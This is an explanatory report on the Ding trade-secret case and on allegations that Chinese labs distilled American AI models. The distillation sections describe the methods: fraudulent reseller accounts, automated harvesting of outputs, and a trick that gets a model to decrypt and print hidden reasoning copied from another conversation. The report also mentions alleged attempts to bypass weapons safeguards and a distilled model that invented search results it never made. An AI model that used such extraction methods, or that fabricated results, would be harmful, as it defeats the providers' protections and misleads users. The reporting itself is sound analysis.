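After the trial, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. On 29 June, Chhabria denied the request on the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. He left the espionage counts for a later ruling.

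The difficulty with those counts was timing, because a defendant must have the required intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. The thefts prosecutors put to the jury were the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about Chinese government bodies came from the autumn and winter of 2023, when Ding was seeking customers, investors and a place in the talent programme.

Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways, both discussed at hearings in May and June 2026. First, Casey Boome, for the government, argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state, because that was what he went on to do. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" in May. In June he said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge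 skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

The prosecutors' second argument was that a theft also took place in December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his personal computer. His dealings with state bodies were under way by then, so if the downloads were also a theft, the intent and the act would coincide. Chhabria did not see how Ding could steal the same documents again by moving them to a different device. He said each upload could count as a separate theft because each one took something new. He also told prosecutors that they had never asked the jury to treat the December downloads as a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

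The government has an argument against the first objection, because the statute covers unauthorised copying and downloading as well as taking, and also covers possession of secrets a person knows to be stolen. But the second objection would remain, and the indictment strengthens it, because each of the 14 counts covers a period ending on 17 April 2023. Ding's new uploads on 2 December 2023 might have been a better basis for an espionage charge, if they contained trade secrets, but the charges didn't include them.

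On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. In the order, quoted by Mint, he held that the evidence was too weak for a rational jury to be sure that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The standard for such an acquittal is high, and a judge cannot overturn a jury's verdict merely because he would have voted differently.

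Press accounts of the ruling were often less precise than the ruling itself. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* said that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China, but the law had not required them to prove that. The article is more accurate in its broader point that the espionage counts had made the case geopolitical, and that without them it was a "serious but ordinary" theft case. The acquittal also does not settle what Ding wanted by the end of 2023. His own documents show that by then he was seeking business and support from Chinese public bodies.

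Fondo told Reuters that he was gratified. The Justice Department later appealed, which prosecutors may do when a judge overrides a jury's guilty verdict. The ruling was the second setback that summer for economic-espionage charges in the district. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July the department dropped a 15-year-old case there against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company.

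### A year less a day

Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers said he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct, that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and that he might have to leave the United States.

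The federal sentencing guidelines range was zero to six months. In a theft case the range depends heavily on the financial loss, so one this low suggests that the calculated loss was small. That is hard to reconcile with the trial argument about ten years of saved work. Chhabria thought the range too lenient. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of a little over $189,000.

 

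Reports differ on the size of the fine added to this restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, both following the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, put it at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said that Ding had hurt people along the way. Less than two weeks earlier, Chhabria's acquittal order had contained the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, applies those words to the theft as well. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the earlier one referred mainly to Ding's plans for the material. Adams and Brown read the ruling roughly that way, as one in which Ding's ineptitude weakened the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

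### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed to penalize people abroad who steal American trade secrets or benefit from the theft. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian hacking-tools broker and the broker's associates, according to the National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

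Under the act, the government has to find that a foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft that threatens American security, foreign policy or economic health. This is an administrative finding, made without a jury, and it does not require proof of a link to a foreign state. If a company meets the test, the U.S. Code requires the president to impose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its property in the United States.

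The sanctions are therefore compatible with the acquittal, and the State Department's language was more careful than the FBI's had been in January. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets". According to Report's Russian-language summary of the statement, *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026), the department cited the seven theft counts and said that Ding acted for himself and for technology companies in China. It also called trade-secret theft a serious threat to national security. Officials could thus keep treating the case as a matter between states after a court had rejected the evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state.

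MiraclePlus, a prominent target of the sanctions, was founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. It grew out of a Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme that Sam Altman then ran. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed capital for a stake, and the indictment describes a signed agreement to that effect. The two accounts could both be partly right if the money never arrived, since Google discovered the theft about five weeks after Ding signed.

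China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said the country's progress in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with "the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'". The Ding case is weak evidence against this claim, because nobody has shown that his files contributed to any Chinese AI system.

### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

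Critics say such prosecutions cast suspicion on scientists and engineers because of where they were born. Much of the evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of the first Trump administration. The Wire China describes the initiative's cases against academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures and says rights groups criticised them. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways.

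One of the failures was the case against Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his ties to a Beijing university from NASA, which funded his research. His trial ended without a verdict in June 2021, and a judge acquitted him that September. According to Arnold & Porter's *Engineering Professor Acquitted* (2021), NASA had received the research it paid for, and prosecutors could not prove Hu knew that its funding restriction applied to Chinese universities. His lawyer, Phil Lomonaco, said in Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* that the FBI had been instructed to look for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

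Ding did take the files and lied about it. The government defends prosecutions like his by pointing to such conduct, which Eisenberg called "a calculated breach of trust". Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks espionage cases, told The Wire China that other defendants had behaved similarly, but less blatantly. Ding's lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026.

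The objection is stronger against the espionage counts. Prosecutors had a strong theft case by March 2024, and eleven months later they added the espionage counts, which relied on slides citing Chinese policy and an application for Chinese public support. Founders in many countries quote government plans when they want government money. If doing so is enough to suggest service to a foreign state, an engineer from China who starts a company there runs a risk that an engineer who goes home to France does not. Chhabria's remark about other countries reflects the same concern, though he called it a feeling and made no finding of bias. A proper test would compare Ding's treatment with that of engineers who took similar files to companies in the United States or allied countries.

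## DeepSeek R1 and the first distillation allegations, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and coding, anyone could download it, and it had apparently cost little to build. A week later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI then said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The dispute involved no stolen files. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned to reason from those outputs, and neither side published enough in 2025 to settle the matter.

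### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer chooses prompts, usually in a subject where the student model is weak and someone can check the answers. The teacher model answers each prompt, often several times, and the developer throws out the poor answers. In mathematics, a program can do this by comparing the teacher's final number with a known solution, but essays need a person or another model to judge them. The developer then trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

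For each token in the answer, the student receives the prompt and the preceding tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely, by minimising the sum of −log *p* over the whole answer, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. A token with a *p* of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and one with a *p* of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the biggest corrections come where the student differs most from the teacher.

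This procedure, called supervised fine-tuning, is good at transferring format, tone and ways of tackling a problem. It adds few facts, because a few thousand answers don't contain many.

Written-out reasoning is much more useful for distillation than bare answers. A student model trained only on the final answer to a competition problem, such as 12, learns almost nothing it can use on the next problem. A full reasoning trace shows how to split the problem up, test a result and abandon a bad approach. The mathematical examples in R1's training data averaged about 6,100 tokens.

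DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation with its own models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, compares two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. The other scored 72.6 per cent after fine-tuning alone, on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1. A company that can distil a strong model can therefore save a lot of computing, but someone has to build the strong model first. The supplement concludes that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

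### An example with 5,000 answers

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) described a small distillation of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The team, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, collected o1's answers to mathematics problems and selected about 5,000, favouring those in which the model reviewed and corrected its own work. It used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to translate them into Chinese, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 training pairs across both languages.

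| What the test measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and general questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning and general questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resistance to misleading questions, in Chinese | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions, in Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safe replies (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

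Although all the training examples were about mathematics, the model's answers to planning questions improved in a small test of 100 questions, graded by three experts. Factual recall did not improve, and it fell by more than six points on the Chinese test. Longer reasoning led the model to make up more information, including the results of web searches it had never made. The model also gave fewer safe replies, which suggests that fine-tuning on examples with no safety content can weaken a student model's existing safeguards.

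The paper is better known for a separate run, in which the team trained a mathematical version of the Alibaba model on tens of thousands of examples. That student model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview, the early version of o1 that the paper's subtitle claims to surpass. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on AIME. The teacher solved 21 of the problems, eight more than the student.

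Huang and colleagues also complained that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. They gave seven attempts to reproduce o1 an openness score out of 100. DeepSeek's R1-Lite, a forerunner of R1, got 20, with no points for disclosing its data or methods. The team gave its own paper 79. DeepSeek's secrecy gave outsiders reason to ask about its training data two months before R1 came out, though it isn't evidence of copying.

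### The market falls and the accusations begin

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) says R1 upended the assumption that cutting-edge AI needs billions of dollars and enormous computing capacity. If that assumption was wrong, Nvidia might sell fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

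The accusations came within two days. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not say what it was. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had noticed people it believed had links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating, according to the report.

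Such heavy use is consistent with distillation, and so is the timing, since DeepSeek trained R1's base model in November and December 2024. But developers also query their competitors' models in bulk to test them. Proving the allegation would require showing what the account holders asked for and that DeepSeek trained a model on the answers. OpenAI and Microsoft published no such evidence in 2025.

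In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up the claim in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, "stealing from leading U.S. AI models." The report also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, and reportedly using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

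Republicans and Democrats on the committee worded the distillation finding differently on the day of the report's release. The Republican majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented unlawful use of training material as a fact. The Democrats' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), called it likely.

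The report cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal, so on this point it does not independently confirm what OpenAI had been saying since January. Later speakers treated it as an independent finding. A year later, Mahmood (2026), testifying to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, quoted the "highly likely" sentence and said independent reporting had corroborated the claim. The word "unlawful" also goes further than anything a court had decided, since breaking a provider's terms of use is not by itself trade-secret theft.

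Many commentators found OpenAI's complaint hypocritical. Gizmodo wrote that a company infamous for taking content from across the web without permission was now attacking a competitor for doing the same to it. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the news organisations that had sued OpenAI, including *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. This is a fair reason to have less sympathy for OpenAI, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

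### What DeepSeek says it did

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes training that began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model DeepSeek had trained on web pages and e-books. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model generated 16 answers, and a program checked whether each final answer was right.

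The training favoured answers that scored above their group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the four right ones. The calculation requires the correct result but no worked solution from a human or another model. In the paper's revised version, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

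R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It started with a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had tidied up. It then did more reinforcement learning, collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the improved model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained again. On this account, R1 did learn from other models' reasoning, but those models were DeepSeek's own earlier ones.

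DeepSeek addressed the allegation about OpenAI in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers deliberately.

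This concession weakens the claim that R1's reasoning came from trial and error alone, because reinforcement learning can only build on things the base model already does occasionally. DeepSeek partly addressed this worry by applying the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model. It was released in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have absorbed o1's reasoning from the web. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's standard version. The result shows that the method works without o1's traces, though on a far weaker model than R1, and it is little evidence of what went into R1.

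The denial is also incomplete. It covers the reasoning examples, and the statement about web pages covers the base model, but neither directly covers the 200,000 other examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from the training of an earlier model. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, they could have been among these examples, where they would have affected R1's style and general helpfulness more than its mathematics. Nobody has shown that this happened.

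Outside researchers mostly found DeepSeek's account believable. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but said that other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed them. Those attempts are evidence that such a model could be built without OpenAI examples, but they do not establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

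Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek's openness in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* but thought it too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is more hostile and raises questions about the cost claims, contamination of the training data and the peer review. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot search it for OpenAI's text. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* still repeated the company's own statement about the data.

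### What the training cost covers

R1's reputation for cheapness rests on two figures that people often misread. The smaller, $294,000, was not published until the *Nature* paper. DeepSeek calculated it in the paper's supplement by multiplying 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, $10,000 to preparing training examples, and $82,000 to R1 itself. The total excludes salaries, preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips, and the base model, on which DeepSeek spent about $6 million.

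The $6 million figure that circulated when the market fell is the cost of a single training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why it is wrong to compare that figure with American labs' total budgets. Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. He put their cost at around $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's.

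Amodei estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about fourfold a year anyway, so a model somewhat weaker than the American ones of a year earlier should cost about an eighth as much. By that measure, DeepSeek was on trend at best. He wrote that the new development was a Chinese company being the first to reach the expected lower cost. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, and the fourfold rate is his guess, but DeepSeek's own figures don't support the popular idea that it did for $6 million what cost others billions.

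### Caught up, or copied?

People explained R1 in two ways. One explanation was that Chinese engineers had caught up despite American controls on chip exports, which raises questions about whether the controls work and whether American labs are moving fast enough. The other was that the engineers had copied American models, and that R1's quality came from them. On that account, the American lead looks real, but rivals can copy some of it, which suggests limiting what they can learn from the models' outputs.

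Both explanations can be partly true. A developer could copy some of a model's reasoning style from its answers, but could not learn from them how to train a large model on fewer chips. Amodei thought the real innovation was V3, the December 2024 model underneath R1, and he credited DeepSeek with engineering advances in how the model stores intermediate results and divides work internally. Most of that achievement would stand even if someone proved that DeepSeek had distilled o1. The copying explanation was also more comfortable for American labs and their investors, because a model trained on an expensive model's answers is poor evidence that expensive models are unnecessary.

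The House committee opens its summary by citing an unnamed American AI executive who says that the US lead over China is closer to three months than to the 18 that some in the industry claim. It then attributes DeepSeek's progress largely to theft and restricted chips. Amodei estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind US models, and R1 arrived about four months after o1-preview. These figures are based on different models and different tasks, and the executive gave no method for the three-month estimate.

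#### Amodei's case for chip controls

Amodei took no position on distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument. He wrote that R1 was easy to match because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and labs were still spending little on it, so several companies could briefly reach the same level. He expected that to end once labs spent hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the technique.

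He then argued that chips would decide the outcome. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many. He said DeepSeek's efficiency did not weaken the case, since every lab would put such savings into larger models. He also wanted the government to ban the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

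Amodei's argument depends heavily on his forecast, as Aschenbrenner's did on his. If the costs of AI methods keep falling faster than the leading labs can put extra chips to use, export controls will gain less time than Amodei hoped. He described DeepSeek's researchers as smart and curious people rather than adversaries, though "beholden to an authoritarian government".

#### OpenAI's submission to the White House

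On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China*, 2025). OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it to the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over users' data.

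Accounts differ on how broad a ban OpenAI wanted from the government. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* describes a ban on DeepSeek in government, the military and intelligence services. It also quotes a broader proposal for friendly countries to ban Chinese equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks, "such as the risk of IP theft". That phrase refers to a risk for people who use Chinese technology. The best-known passages on DeepSeek in OpenAI's submission concern Chinese state power and a shrinking US lead, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation six weeks earlier. Anthropic raised serious concerns about R1 in its own submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

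The Internet Governance Project (2025) accused OpenAI of playing "the geopolitical card" to get a competitor banned, and called this a tiresome trope after the campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI did stand to gain from a ban, but the privacy warning has some basis because Chinese law gives the state power over companies' data. That warning applies mainly to people who use DeepSeek's own app, since anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines without sending data to China. The warning about manipulated models is harder to dismiss, because users can't easily inspect what training has put into the weights.

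#### The "Sputnik moment"

On 26 January, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase stuck. The Soviet Union's launch of the first artificial satellite in 1957 had alarmed Americans because it was a Soviet achievement, so the comparison suggested that China had caught up through its own work. Two days earlier, Andreessen had praised R1 as a gift to the world. Yet his remark about nightly Chinese downloads, which Aschenbrenner had quoted in 2024, suggested that China was copying.

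The comparison is loose because DeepSeek put R1 on the internet, whereas Soviet engineers didn't publish their rocket designs. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025, and American researchers were among those who adopted its methods. Sun said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### The four checks applied to R1

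R1 easily passes the first check, since Amodei, OpenAI, Sacks and the House committee all named DeepSeek. No earlier case had drawn so much attention so quickly.

R1's effect on policy is harder to show. On 23 January, before the market fell, Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. That order led to the Action Plan, to which OpenAI contributed. In April the administration restricted sales of the H20 to China, as Amodei had urged, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The timing is consistent with R1 having had some influence, but Washington had already tightened chip controls in 2022 and 2023 without any such shock. The committee's own recommendations would not stop a customer from training on a model's answers. They were to expand and better enforce export controls, reward insiders who report violations,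 and have the Commerce Department watch Chinese progress towards advanced AI (Mintz, 2025).

Most of the people involved had made the same case before R1. Amodei begins his essay by recalling that he had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. OpenAI (2025) presented its March proposals as building on an earlier plan to strengthen American leadership. Robert Work had warned of another Sputnik moment years before DeepSeek existed. R1 gave them a vivid example, but it seems to have affected how close people thought the race was more than whether they thought there was one.

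Anyone could download R1 and test it, so people could check whether a Chinese company had come close to the American leaders without trusting DeepSeek, but the claim that it had copied them still depended on evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had not published. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride". American agencies later made their own findings.

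## The evidence for large-scale distillation, 2026

American companies accused Chinese ones of distillation in much more detail in 2026 than OpenAI had after R1, and in September three American security agencies published their own accusations. There is now a good case that people working for several Chinese AI companies used disguised accounts to collect very large numbers of answers from American models. The case is much weaker for the common conclusion that copying explains how good Chinese models have become. The accusers hold nearly all the records, so outsiders can check some of the methods and dates but hardly any of the numbers.

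### How many exchanges

Reuters quoted parts of OpenAI's 12 February memo to the House Select Committee in a report carried by The News. In the memo, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief, the memo also described unauthorised resellers and possible attempts to get round ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI is the only source for these claims, including the identification of the employees. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted that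 OpenAI had not backed its accusations with a detailed explanation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the 2025 dispute, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. Google reported a separate case that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

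The numbers then grew quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic next accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the traffic included, according to Anthropic |
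|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collecting Claude's written reasoning to train the Qwen models; help with Alibaba's own AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Collecting reasoning; answering Kimi customers with Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Collecting reasoning; answering some DeepSeek customers with Claude |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up reasoning it had already collected |
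| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude; grading answers |

These add up to about 190 million, presumably the source of the often-quoted "nearly 200 million", which Reuters attributes to Anthropic in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The sum combines periods of very different lengths. It also overlaps with the period in which Anthropic counted Alibaba's 28.8 million, so the two shouldn't be added. Because Anthropic did not say what period its February count covered, nobody can calculate a growth rate from 16 million to 190 million.

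Many of these exchanges were not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed requests meant for Kimi to Claude and showed its customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations for training, but any it didn't save served only to answer its customers. Alibaba's campaign targeted, among other things, agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job such as repairing a program over many steps. Each step can be a separate exchange, so if a typical task took 100 exchanges, 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 million tasks.

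The counts could also be too low, since they include only what Anthropic detected. Some labs didn't need an account to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to harvest its customers' conversations. Anthropic gives no September count for either.

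### Who sent the requests

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese labs reach it through resellers, known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts under false identities. Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to find out who was behind the accounts in February. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

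If Anthropic read the metadata correctly, the link to individual employees is strong evidence, because an unrelated customer would have little reason to send requests containing details of Moonshot's senior staff. The quick switch to a new model is weaker evidence, since any heavy user might switch quickly.

The resellers make it harder to say how much each lab took. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It therefore cannot identify a lab from the account alone and has to separate the traffic by other means, which it describes only in outline. Its list of labs is probably more reliable than its count for each one.

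Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a summary of its findings and one prompt that approximated the real ones. The September report is more specific about methods. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains and a network address that other companies can look for, but it lists none for the seven labs, so outsiders have no way to repeat the attribution. There may be a good reason for this, since a lab that learned how Anthropic had caught it could avoid the same mistake.

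OpenAI's case against Moonshot has less evidence of who was responsible, though outsiders can check part of the method. The case concerns the written reasoning of OpenAI's models, which the company hides from customers. OpenAI sends the reasoning as an encrypted block, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, says the operators copied an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out, without breaking the encryption themselves.

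OpenAI first saw small numbers of these requests at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 of them from more than 4,000 users. It eventually found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for this attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop it would not share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the requests worked.

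Independent researchers confirmed the weakness in a paper dated 10 August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They described feeding encrypted reasoning from the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. They ran the test in early July, around the time OpenAI first noticed the activity, so some of the earliest requests might have been research.

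The paper does not help identify who else used the trick, but Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using nearly the same one on Claude. Anthropic's accusation gives OpenAI's attribution some support, although the companies share information about these campaigns and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, its best-known model, on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*. OpenAI dates the peak of the July campaign to more than a week later, so the requests made at that peak could not have helped to train K3 as Moonshot first released it.

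No court has tested the companies' evidence. Caixin Global (2026) reports that American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither American nor Chinese law gives a clear, usable definition of distillation. A lawsuit would let the accused demand the records and question the people who interpreted them, as Ding's lawyers did with Google's files. The accused have said little in their own defence. None of the three labs named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September.

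### The joint advisory of 8 September

The American government makes the accusation most fully in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. They say that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

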